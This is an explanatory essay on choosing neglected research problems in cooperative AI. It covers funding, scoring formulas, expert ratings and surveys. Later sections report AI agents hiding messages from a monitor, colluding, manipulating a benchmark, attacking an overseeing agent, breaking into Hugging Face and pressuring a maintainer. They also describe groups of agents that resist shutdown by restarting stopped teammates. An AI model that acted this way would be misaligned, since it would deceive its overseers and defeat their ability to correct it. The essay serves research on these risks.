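Competition also affects which kinds of work people neglect. Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, model researchers who can aim for an elite journal or do safe work for an ordinary one. Risky projects are worth more if they succeed. A successful paper is worth 1 in the ordinary journal and 1 plus a premium in the elite journal. The table shows their result for a large field when the elite journal has room for a quarter of the researchers.

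| Premium for the elite journal | Researchers who aim for it | Chance that each of their projects succeeds | Researchers who do safe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 25% | None |

In every row, a quarter of all researchers succeed with an ambitious project. As the premium rises, these successes become more valuable but the safe work disappears, so the share of researchers who produce anything falls from 75% to 25%. Gross and Bergstrom see a benefit in this, because other incentives make scientists too cautious. In cooperative AI, the safe work would include maintaining a testbed or repeating somebody's experiment with a newer model. If the field becomes more fashionable, this work could become more neglected even as the number of researchers grows.

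These are mathematical models of science in general, so a funder can't use them to identify which problems in cooperative AI have too many people working on them. A likely candidate is testing new language models on matrix games, since these experiments are inexpensive to run and quick to publish.

### Counting papers, people and money

The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in 2024 that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity had gone into interactions between AI systems, but it gave no figure. Shah told Heaven two years later that there "just isn't really a field of research for multi-agent safety yet". Both were asking for more work on the subject at the time, so a count from someone else would be useful.

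A count of papers depends heavily on the search terms. Searching for "multi-agent" brings in a lot of work on teams that share a goal, much of which companies would pay for anyway, while searching for "cooperative AI" misses work by economists on price-setting algorithms and by cryptographers on proofs of identity. Paper counts lag a few years behind the start of a project. They also give every paper equal weight, so twenty near-identical experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma would make a problem look less neglected than one careful test of a protocol that companies use.

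Counting people avoids some of these difficulties but creates others. Sixty authors who each spend a tenth of their time on a subject do the work of six full-time researchers. The Concordia contest had 197 participants, so a fair number of people will try a cooperation problem when someone sets one up for them, but few may have kept working on it. A count based on publications also leaves out company staff who publish nothing. The number of people who could easily switch to a problem may be a better predictor of how neglected it will be next year than the number working on it now.

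Money is easier to count, because funders announce it. The amounts below are not comparable enough to add up.

| Funder | Announced amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2021 | $15 million | It covers several years, and pays for events and teaching as well as research. |
| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year | This is its total funding, which may include other subjects. |
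| Joint call, 2026 | Up to $10 million | The partners may award less. |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Much of it is for secure infrastructure, and some may overlap with the joint call. |

#### From one donor to several

In 2021 most of the dedicated funding for cooperative AI came from one donor, now called Macroscopic Ventures. By its 2025 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation had made grants of between £10,000 and £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. A project that the foundation turned down had few other potential funders.

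The joint call of June 2026 brought in Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google's charitable arm. It offers up to $10 million, two-thirds of the foundation's initial commitment. Schmidt Sciences usually funds long projects through a series of one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones, so researchers could eventually receive less than the amount announced.

Applications closed in August, and the partners planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026. By early December they did not appear to have published the awards or the number of applicants. The number matters because a call for proposals can attract enough researchers that the problems it describes as neglected no longer are. If 60 teams applied, many of them will get funding. If 1,000 applied, plenty of researchers already want to work on these problems, and another applicant would add little. Some of the rejected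 teams may also go ahead with other funding.

ARIA's programme is much larger. It aims to let agents coordinate, negotiate and check one another's claims securely on people's behalf. It funds open tools and fundamental research, including three research centres meant to give these subjects a lasting base in Britain. It is also building the Arena, a testing ground for agents, with Andon Labs and two other partners. ARIA first planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to do so in early 2027. Much of the work of building a general testbed for negotiating agents may therefore already be under way, so it makes sense for researchers planning one to read the Arena's specification first.

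Scaling Trust alone is nearly twice as large as the British government's Alignment Project, which had over £27 million for research on making AI systems act as intended, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project made its first grants to 60 projects in February 2026. Given the size of Scaling Trust, a claim of neglect from 2021 or 2024 needs checking again, particularly for work on secure infrastructure. The comparison doesn't show that multi-agent safety now gets more effort than alignment, because AI companies do a great deal of alignment research themselves.

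Other parts of cooperative AI have gained less from the new money. The Foresight Institute funds tools for group decisions, but the joint call doesn't, so a mediation project has fewer potential funders than a project on agent identity.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* no longer covers tuition or living costs. Fellows get $7,000 a year for computing and conferences and $600 for wellbeing and productivity. The fellowship is therefore unlikely to determine whether someone can do a doctorate, but it could influence their topic, since fellows can renew it only if they keep working on cooperative AI.

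Funding totals don't show whether there are enough good people to use the money. The Cooperative AI Foundation left part of its 2024 grant budget unspent, so money was probably not the only thing in short supply. Funders also overlap in whom they support. Chandler Smith, a listed grantee of the Foresight Institute, works at the foundation. Two funders can thus pay largely the same people for largely the same work.

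### When neglect is a poor guide

Some problems are neglected because every competent person who looked at them gave up. Whether neglect is a bad sign therefore depends on whether specialists have examined the problem. Suppose half of all problems are solvable, and specialists examine them all, abandoning 80% of the hopeless ones and, by mistake, 20% of the solvable ones. An abandoned problem then has only a 20% chance of being solvable. If no specialist had examined a problem, its neglect would not be evidence either way, and its chance would still be 50%.

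Safety between different companies' agents is neglected mostly because the problem is new, as companies have only recently begun to deploy agents that deal with one another. The lack of a good definition of collective agency is mostly due to difficulty, since researchers have proposed several and none works well in practice. The quickest way to find out why a problem is neglected is often to ask someone who stopped working on it. It is encouraging if they stopped because their funding ran out, but if they tried for three years and found that it can't be done with existing data, that is a good reason to choose another problem.

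Neglectedness counts in a problem's favour only if each extra researcher adds less than the one before. In a very new field, each may add more. Someone who invents a method for detecting collusion needs a testbed to try it in and a rival method to compare it with. If one researcher alone produces 1 unit of value, two together produce 4 and three together produce 9, then a newcomer adds 5 by joining a pair but only 1 by starting alone on an equally important problem.

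In their joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners encourage teams that build testbeds to collaborate with teams working on other problems, and they let those other teams ask for the testbeds they need. A funder can also pay for several people at once, as ARIA plans to do with its research centres. A student usually can't, so she may do better joining a small, active group than taking on a problem nobody else has touched.

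Increasing returns can also strengthen the case for starting early. Say a project on an established topic is sure to be worth 3. A project on a new topic is worth only 2 in itself but has a 20% chance of leading to further projects worth another 10, so it is worth 4 on average. If it leads nowhere, other researchers can leave the topic alone. The person who starts will get little of the credit for the later projects, which gives funders a reason to reward her for taking the risk.

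A crowded field can also contain a question that nobody is working on. Digital identity already attracts many researchers and plenty of commercial money, and the joint call excludes proposals that merely apply existing identity systems to AI agents. But the call includes the question of how to update or withdraw an agent's identity when people can copy the agent, modify it or merge it with another. If one of a thousand copies of an agent commits fraud, should the other 999 lose their credentials? Designers of human identity systems never had to answer this. A cryptographer could work on it using methods that colleagues have already tested, which makes it more tractable than most problems in an empty field.

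However, any question becomes neglected if a researcher makes it narrow enough. Probably nobody has tested whether agents hoard restaurant tables more often on Tuesdays, but it is hard to think of anyone who needs to know. A gap in the literature is worth filling only if the answer would change what somebody does. The operator of an agent marketplace, for example, would need to know what to do about the 999 copies.

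## Combining the judgements: formulas, scores and a worked ranking

Importance, tractability and neglectedness often favour different problems, so a researcher needs a way to weigh them against one another. The usual method is to multiply three fractions, as 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their careers, developed this version from a framework by the funder Coefficient Giving, with help from staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

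(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra unit of effort) = good done ÷ extra unit of effort

The fractions measure importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "Share solved" and "proportional increase" each appear in one numerator and one denominator, so they cancel. The product is the good that one more unit of effort would do.

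Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 100 points, so each per cent solved is worth 1 point. Suppose also that the problem has already had 20 researcher-years of work, and that doubling this would solve 5% of it. One more researcher-year is a 5% increase in effort. If progress is proportional to added effort, that year would solve 0.25% of the problem and be worth 0.25 points.

### Logarithmic returns

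Progress is rarely even, because researchers tend to answer the easiest questions first. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress. Going from 20 to 40 researcher-years, for example, achieves as much as going from 40 to 80. Under this assumption, the extra year in the example is worth 0.35 points, because the early part of a doubling achieves more than the later part.

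Cotton-Barratt explains why a whole research area might behave like this. Suppose an area has ten questions that take a month each, ten that take ten months each and ten that take 100 months each, and all the answers are equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easiest questions get ten answers from the first ten months of work, ten more from the next 100 months and ten more from the next 1,000.

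For this to work, the questions must vary enormously in difficulty, the hard ones must not be systematically more or less valuable, and no single answer can be worth far more than the rest. Cooperative AI may not meet the last condition. For example, a workable definition of collective agency might be worth more than all the partial results before it, and progress would then come in one jump.

Returns can also fall more slowly than the logarithmic assumption predicts. Cotton-Barratt simulated researchers working on 100 questions at once. When total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of further effort fell by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 questions covering a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

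Some evidence fits the assumption. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year stayed roughly constant while spending on research grew exponentially, though a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to a field grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones.

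If progress in cooperative AI grows with the square root of total effort, ten times as much effort makes the next year of work about a third as valuable, rather than a tenth as valuable, as it would be with logarithmic returns. Assuming logarithmic returns would then overstate the advantage of an empty topic over an otherwise similar crowded one. But counting first-rate contributors is a rough way to measure progress, so these counts are weak evidence about any particular field.

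### A ranking of three problems

With logarithmic returns, the gain from two extra researcher-years is:

gain = V × d × log2(1 + 2/E) × t

V is the value of solving the whole problem, d is the share that a doubling of effort would solve, and E is the effort the problem already has, in researcher-years. The logarithm gives the number of doublings that two more years represent. t is the chance that a result transfers to advanced agents in real use. The standard product doesn't include t, but scores for research on simple agents need it. All the numbers in the table are invented.

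| Problem | V | d | E | t | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** working out what other agents want | 100 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.48 |
| **B:** fallback bargaining for agents with incompatible commitments | 60 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| **C:** proving an agent's identity | 100 | 0.10 | 200 | 0.9 | 0.13 |

For A, adding two years to the existing 20 is about 0.14 of a doubling. This would solve about 0.69% of the problem, which is worth 0.69 points if the result transfers. A 70% chance of transfer reduces this to 0.48. C is as important as A, twice as tractable and more likely to transfer, but it comes last because so many people have already worked on it.

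A's lead over B is too small to be meaningful. Raising B's chance of transfer from 30% to 31% would lift its gain to 0.49, above A's, and nobody can estimate such a chance to within one percentage point. C would stay last even if its results were certain to transfer, since its gain would be only 0.14.

An error in E can matter more. If companies have done another ten researcher-years of unpublished work on B, B's gain falls to 0.25, about half of A's. 80,000 Hours guards against such errors by assuming that any problem already gets at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

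80,000 Hours uses a scale on which two extra points mean ten times the impact, so it can add scores instead of multiplying them. It is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems differ by at least four points, and treats a difference of three or fewer as a close call. A is worth 3.7 times as much as C, a difference of about one point, so the ranking of all three problems would be a close call. This standard may be too strict here, because 80,000 Hours set it for comparing causes as different as global health and factory farming. Within one field, an assessor who is too optimistic about AI research will probably be too optimistic about all three problems.

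The ranking so far leaves out misuse. Suppose a result on A has a 10% chance of transferring but doing as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, because swindlers get the most use out of it. That leaves a 60% chance of the good outcome, so 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 replaces 0.7 in the formula and A's score falls to 0.34. If the chance of harm is 2% for B and 5% for C, their scores fall to 0.41 and 0.11, and B now ranks first.

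The size of the possible harm matters as much as its likelihood. If misuse of A could do ten times as much harm as A could do good, a 7% chance of misuse would make the work harmful on balance, even though the result would help nine times as often as it harmed.

### Critch's scores and the replies

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten areas of AI research. Existential safety means preventing AI from causing harm as bad as human extinction. One of the scores, "educational value", is how much a researcher who cares about existential safety would learn from the area. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and doesn't combine them into a total.

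| Area (scores out of 10) | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (making AI's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
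| Agent foundations (theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | **2** | **6** | **4** | **0** |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together by trial and error. Critch gave it a low score for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger society. He thought more highly of work on cooperation between separately trained agents with competing goals, though he warned that machines could become so good at cooperating with one another that they exclude people.

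His favourite areas are those that could help governments. He argues that officials find it hard to demand something of technology companies until researchers have shown it is feasible. A company can easily dismiss a demand if meeting it would take ten more years of research, but not if existing algorithms can meet it.

The scores appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, where replies disputed many of them. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop preference learning, questioned the score of 1 for robustness. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so research on reliability mostly leads them to release it sooner. Christiano thought companies trade reliability against other qualities such as speed, so the same research would also make the released systems more reliable. Critch answered that reliability matters so much to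 companies that one can treat it as the only factor. The score depends on a testable claim about how companies behave.

Koen Holtman, who once worked for a maker of medical equipment, questioned the high scores. Regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and can keep a product off the market if the records aren't good enough. He argued that they could treat AI companies the same way without new research. If he is right, a lack of algorithms isn't holding governments back, and work on accountability would change less than Critch supposed.

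Other replies questioned whether anyone can score the areas separately. Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that how hard it is to make progress in one area may depend on progress in the others. Another commenter suggested, for example, that an AI that helps two people draw up a contract, within rules set by a third, may first need to be good at doing what a single person wants. Work on preference learning, which scored 1, could then be necessary for the kind of tool that earned social choice a 7.

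Sammy Martin, who was studying voting among agents that learn by trial and error, asked whether research that looks for rules to make such agents cooperate should count as social choice. The same project would score 7 or 2 depending on the answer.

A reviewer writing as Raemon noticed that a low score can mean two different things. Critch gave robustness a 1 mainly because he thought it would do little good. He gave agent foundations a 3 because he thought it could do either a lot of good or a lot of harm. A researcher could improve the second kind of work by choosing its applications carefully, but couldn't tell that from the score. Two separate scores, as in the harm calculation above, would avoid this problem.

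### Hendrycks and Woodside's ratings

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside rated twelve areas of safety research from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability. The table shows five of these areas, with the dots converted to numbers.

| Area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative AI** | **3** | **3** | **1** |
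| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Resisting adversarial attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI for defensive computer security | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted cooperative AI partly because a group of cooperating AIs might restrain one that was seeking power. They gave it one dot for tractability because research on several agents making long sequences of decisions was then especially difficult. They also advised against methods that would help agents collude. A general willingness to help strangers, by contrast, does little for a cartel, because a cartel depends on its members favouring one another.

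Their three dots for neglectedness can be consistent with Critch's score of 4 out of 10 for multi-agent reinforcement learning, because the broad subject can be crowded while cooperative AI gets very little research. One reader raised the apparent contradiction, noting that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020 alone, but many of those papers have nothing to do with safety.

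The two exercises also define neglect differently. Critch compares the progress an area has made with the progress it needs, and he gave interpretability 6 out of 10. Hendrycks and Woodside look mainly at people and money, and gave transparency, a very similar area, only one dot because many funders already supported it. Both scores could be right if a lot of money had produced little progress. The product formula should measure neglect by people and money alone, because slow progress already lowers the tractability score.

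### How the scores have aged

Critch's forecasts run to 2030, but some of them already look accurate. He expected preference learning to attract plenty of commercial effort, and companies now routinely train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This doesn't show whether preference learning research was as unhelpful to safety as he claimed.

Critch also doubted that multi-agent reinforcement learning would pay much more attention to society's interests as it grew. In 2026, Rohin Shah still said that multi-agent safety was hardly a field. Critch's worry about fleets of machines looks better founded after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

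When Shah replied to Critch in 2020, he was much more optimistic than Critch that governance would cope with AI without special effort. He now helps to promote research on groups of agents. This puts him closer to Critch's priorities, but it doesn't show that he now agrees with Critch about governance, which is a different subject.

Hendrycks and Woodside's single-dot rating for tractability was soon out of date. Within a few years, researchers were running large experiments on interacting agents, such as the Concordia contest and Kumar and colleagues' study of science teams. Language models made this possible because they can act in a new setting without special training for it. It is still unclear how far such results transfer to agents in real use. In the formula, d has probably risen since 2022, and t is now the bigger concern.

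Their neglectedness score of three dots has held up better, though the new money for secure infrastructure would justify a lower score for that part of the field. Later events provide much less evidence about importance, because the worst conflicts between AI systems have not happened. Even if one did, it would not show how likely it had been.

### Common objections to scoring

The most common error is counting the same fact twice. Suppose an assessor thinks that two more people could achieve little on problem C because 200 researcher-years have already answered the easy questions. If she halves d for this reason, C's gain falls from 0.13 to 0.06, even though E already accounts for those 200 researcher-years. She should reduce d only if she thinks that even another 200 researcher-years would solve less than 10% of the problem.

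Changing the definition of a problem halfway through causes larger errors. Suppose an assessor narrows C to the identities of copied agents, which have received only ten researcher-years of work, but still uses the value of solving the whole identity problem. The gain rises from 0.13 to 2.4. 80,000 Hours warns that importance and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. It adds that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one even when the assessor makes no mistake, so a fair comparison needs problems of similar breadth.

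*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* describes a related error, which is to score an approach as if it were a problem. ("BOTEC" stands for back-of-the-envelope calculation.) For example, software that checks whether countries are keeping their promises is one approach to preventing war, but no amount of work on it can prevent wars that start for other reasons. If the software could prevent at most 5% of the harm from war, then V should be 5% of the value of ending war.

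Scores can also look more exact than they are. Hendrycks and Woodside gave automated moral philosophy, which nobody was working on, the same three dots for neglectedness as areas with a handful of researchers. The dots are not quantities, so although multiplying them gives 18 for defensive computer security and 9 for cooperative AI, this doesn't mean that security work is twice as valuable. 80,000 Hours says its own scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it doesn't believe this. A very high score may be a mistake, and work that seems unimportant sometimes turns out to be unexpectedly useful.

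Assessors may exaggerate differences in tractability in particular. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of someone who accepts that one cause is 300 times larger than another but says it may be 100 times less tractable. The article calls this a very strong claim. With a 100-fold difference, if doubling the effort solved 100% of one problem, it would solve only 1% of the other, and few important problems could be solved by one doubling. At the other extreme, if each doubling solved 1% of a problem, a thousandfold increase in effort would solve only about 10% of it, and most solvable problems are probably easier than that.

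80,000 Hours gave similar figures in 2017, when it began to define tractability by doublings, of 10–100% for problems where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow. But its scoring table goes down to 0.01%, and some problems in cooperative AI may belong near the bottom. For example, if a study needs records that companies refuse to share, doubling the number of researchers may achieve almost nothing. The argument for a narrow range doesn't apply when nobody has a feasible plan.

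Oesterheld (2017) raises a more basic objection in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*. The product equals the expected value of the work only if people define the three factors in an idealised way. The factors are then no longer simple rules of thumb, and he doubts that people normally use such definitions. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* also notes that very few people try to solve the equation with real numbers.

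Most people therefore use the three factors as a checklist. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for instance, lists a question under each factor instead of giving a score. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (2016) argues that using several criteria protects against a major error in any one of them. This is true of a checklist, where a problem has to do well on several criteria, but not of the product, where overestimating one factor tenfold makes the result ten times too high.

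### Personal fit and portfolios

The formula treats all researchers as equally productive. 80,000 Hours says that the best people in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, a far larger difference than any in the table of A, B and C. Suppose a cryptographer gets as much done in two years on C as an average researcher would in eight. Her gain on C is 0.51, so if she would only be average at A, she should choose C, the lowest-ranked problem.

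But people tend to underestimate how much they can come to know and care about a new subject. A student who has just finished a degree in game theory may rule out problem C too quickly because it involves cryptography.

A single ranking is also a poor guide for a funder. Suppose a funder can pay for 40 researcher-years, and the original figures for A, B and C are correct. Spending all 40 on A would gain 5.5 points. Spending 26 on A and 14 on B would gain 6.5, because the last 14 years on A would add less than the first 14 on B.

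With logarithmic returns, the best total effort for each problem is proportional to V × d × t, which is 3.5 for A, 1.8 for B and 9 for C. So C should get more effort in total than A and B together. But C already has so much that the funder should add no researchers to it until A and B have together received about 88 more researcher-years. C's low ranking is therefore no reason for the people already working on it to leave in large numbers.

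Uncertainty is another reason to spread the money. Hendrycks and Woodside decline to name one area as the most important because they want a diverse portfolio. A funder that backs both A and B will still have useful results if B's theory does not apply to real agents. 80,000 Hours recommends that people who coordinate think in the same way, asking where the group has too few people and what each member does better than the others. Even a student writing a single thesis can ask which problems other students are choosing.

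### Using the formula to decide what to find out

The formula can't separate A from B, but it does show that B's rank depends on its chance of transfer. Suppose the estimate of 30% means that this chance is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and that a three-month pilot study with current agents would show which. If it is 50%, the researcher spends the remaining 21 months on B and gains 0.70. If it is 10%, she switches to A and gains 0.42. Her average gain is 0.56, more than the 0.48 from starting on A straight away, even though the pilot contributes nothing else.

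Putting numbers on a judgement also helps other people challenge it. Holtman could dispute the score for accountability because Critch had explained what he thought the research would change. The last unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course encourages a similar habit without numbers by asking students which future developments could change their choice of research area. Someone who chose A over B might reconsider if researchers showed that current agents correctly use a fallback bargaining procedure when their commitments clash.

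## How gaps are found: field surveys, expert polls, incidents and funding calls

Researchers need a list of candidate problems before they can rank them with a formula. To build one, they read surveys of the field, ask experts what matters, study past incidents and look at what funders offer to pay for. These methods often point to the same gaps in cooperative AI, but that is partly because the same people are involved in several of them.

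### Field surveys

Hammond and colleagues started their list of 40 research directions from three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They then looked for mechanisms, which they call risk factors, that could lead to any of these failures. For each failure and each risk factor, they wrote a definition, described how it might arise, looked for real events or experiments, and proposed research. They left out any risk that could arise in much the same way with a single AI system. The table gives an example and one proposed direction for each of the seven risk factors.

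| Risk factor | Example | One proposed direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries:** some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent that aimed to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. | Let agents reveal and prove private facts |
| **Network effects:** a network behaves differently from its parts | A model correctly answered about 96% of questions about some news articles, but under 60% after eight rewrites by AI. | Evaluate and monitor whole networks |
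| **Selection pressures:** training and users' choices favour some traits | Over many generations of a simulated dilemma, Claude agents kept cooperating while GPT-4 agents cooperated less and less. | Test agents against varied partners |
| **Destabilising dynamics:** agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | Share prices collapsed suddenly in the "flash crash" of 2010. | Monitor and stabilise such systems |
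| **Commitment and trust:** agents can't rely on promises, or bind themselves too rigidly | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system would have launched nuclear missiles if the country's leaders could no longer act. | Limit the commitments agents can make |
| **Emergent agency:** a group has goals or abilities that no member has | None among advanced agents | Develop theories of how groups acquire goals |
| **Multi-agent security:** groups of agents create new openings for attack | Agents attacked the agent overseeing them, though nobody had prompted them to. | Test groups with simulated attacks |

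#### Detecting collusion

The research directions on collusion start from evidence that AI systems may already be colluding. Besides the German petrol stations, Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model hid a message for another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the much weaker GPT-2 could not do it. A company that monitors its agents only by reading their messages to one another could therefore miss collusion.

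In early 2025, most studies of AI collusion used simple learning programs in simulated markets, and only a few used language models. The field lacked a detector that works in complex settings, whatever form the collusion takes. Bonjour and colleagues had proposed a general measure based on information theory. A detector of this kind can look for decisions more closely linked than the agents' circumstances explain.

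Private communication between agents is hard to detect because their decisions can be linked without any contact. For example, two pricing agents built on the same model may choose the same price because they reason alike. A student could test a detector on pairs of agents with the same model and pairs with different models, each with and without a private channel. If the detector flagged every pair that shared a model, it would be useless in a market where most agents come from two or three developers.

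#### Rewarding others for cooperating

Some research directions start with a solution that exists only in simple settings. In "peer incentivisation", agents reward one another for cooperating. Suppose each restaurant assistant promises to give the other 0.6 points for booking only one table. The payoff table shows what assistant A then gets.

| | B books one table | B hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one table** | 1 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 1 | −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 |
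| **A hoards** | 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 | 0 |

A now does better by booking one table whatever B does, and the same holds for B. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out, so each assistant gets the full point.

This works because the assistants know the payoffs, can see who hoarded and have a way to pay. Researchers want agents to learn to make such payments on their own. In a related approach called opponent shaping, an agent influences how others learn without paying them. Hammond and colleagues report that these methods had worked only for relatively simple agents, and that nobody had really transferred them to language-model agents or to real settings where agents can monitor and reward one another. A researcher could start to fill this gap by giving current agents a way to check bookings and make payments.

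#### What a field survey can hide

A survey of this kind doesn't rank its directions. The report has 44 authors, but it states that authorship doesn't mean endorsing every claim, so a direction's place on the list is not the result of a vote. The number of directions under a heading is also a poor guide to its priority. Emergent agency has four directions and no example, while miscoordination has three and an experiment of its own. Some directions also overlap. The tools for monitoring a collective agent, for instance, would be largely the same as those for monitoring a network.

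A survey's starting point affects which gaps it can reveal. Hammond and colleagues looked for failures in multi-agent systems, and they acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits. They mention that AI could mediate human disputes, but none of their 40 directions is about helping people cooperate, so a reader who used only this survey would miss that gap.

Claims about gaps also go out of date. The survey appeared in February 2025, and Anthropic has since run the experiments in which language-model sellers fixed prices. Before starting on a gap from the list, a researcher should check the past year's work on that topic.

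### Expert polls

A poll can supply the ranking that a field survey lacks. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security. O'Brien works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank separate from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The team invited 515 people between December 2024 and February 2025, and 53 of them rated at least one topic. About half of those who gave their background were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

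Respondents first chose categories that matched their expertise. For each topic in a category, they said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the topic's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

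O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the topics. They left out 29 topics with too few ratings, so the ranking covers 76. The table shows the two categories closest to cooperative AI.

| Topic | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Category: multi-agent interactions*** | | | |
| Metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| Security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 8 |
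| Safety and emergent functions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 11 |
| Transparency, information and communication | 4.00 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 4.43 | 3.80 | 17 |
| Network effects and instability | 4.33 | 3.83 | 18 |
| ***Category: cooperative AI and mechanism design*** | | | |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 3.00 | 3.75 | 56 |
| Human–AI collaboration | 3.20 | 3.50 | 57 |
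| Mechanism design and communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 64 |

(Mechanism design means choosing rules so that self-interested agents produce a good outcome.)

The Cooperative AI Foundation's field covers most of both categories, so looking up only "cooperative AI" in this ranking would make experts seem to value the field less than they do. In 2025 the foundation made it a top priority to measure how cooperative, spiteful or easy to coerce an agent is. That work falls under metrics and evaluations, which ranked 7th.

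The gap between the two categories comes mainly from their importance scores. The importance statement is about preventing disasters, so a method that brought large joint gains but prevented no disaster should score low. Respondents also tended to favour evaluation and monitoring over theory in every part of the poll. Both factors may have lowered the score for peer incentives, though Hammond and colleagues list peer incentives first among their directions on conflict.

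The poll does provide some support from outside the foundation for multi-agent work. It ended before the incidents of 2025 and 2026, so the high score for security was not a reaction to them. Based on the results, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years.

#### Who answered, and what they could answer

Only four to seven people rated each topic in the table. Seven rated the importance of metrics and evaluations, which ranked 7th. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the topic would have ranked 14th. The top-ranked topic, forecasting the new abilities that appear as models grow, got its perfect importance score from three people.

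The ratings also come from different people for different topics. The team invited mainly researchers whose papers it had chosen as examples of each topic, and respondents then picked their own categories. A researcher who thought collusion between AIs was a minor problem would be unlikely to have written a paper about it. There is no reason to expect everyone to overrate their own subject equally, so the ranking may be distorted. The answers were anonymous and respondents did not have to give their specialty, so nobody can correct for this bias.

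The poll also isn't fully independent of the field survey. The example papers on multi-agent topics include work led by Sumeet Motwani and Vincent Conitzer, who both contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues. Both were presumably invited, but we can't tell whether either replied.

Respondents could rate only what was on the list. It had no separate entry for bargaining failures or severe conflict between AI systems, which the foundation considers especially important, and it included coercion only as part of metrics and evaluations. Respondents proposed 16 further directions, which suggests that the list missed other topics too.

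The importance question also doesn't distinguish between disasters above its threshold of 100 deaths, so someone could strongly agree with the statement both for a problem that could kill 200 people and for one that could kill everyone. The poll has no question about neglectedness, though the tractability question captures part of it, since another $10 million achieves less where many people already work. A topic's high rank therefore shows that some specialists find it promising, but the reader still has to find out who is already working on it.

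### Incidents

Studying incidents has the advantage that nobody needs to argue about whether the failure is possible. In his August 2026 essay, Anderson draws on three:

- Agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated their attack on Hugging Face.
- During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a piece of open-source software to accept a harmful change. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated with one another.
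- A hacking group used a team of Claude agents in an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

Anderson's main conclusion is that a group of safe agents may not be safe. Suppose each of ten agents obeys any order to stop, but also restarts any teammate that has stopped, because its job is to keep a service running. A developer who tests one agent alone will find that it obeys, but the group will keep running unless somebody stops all ten at once. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who prove that a group can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it accepts correction.

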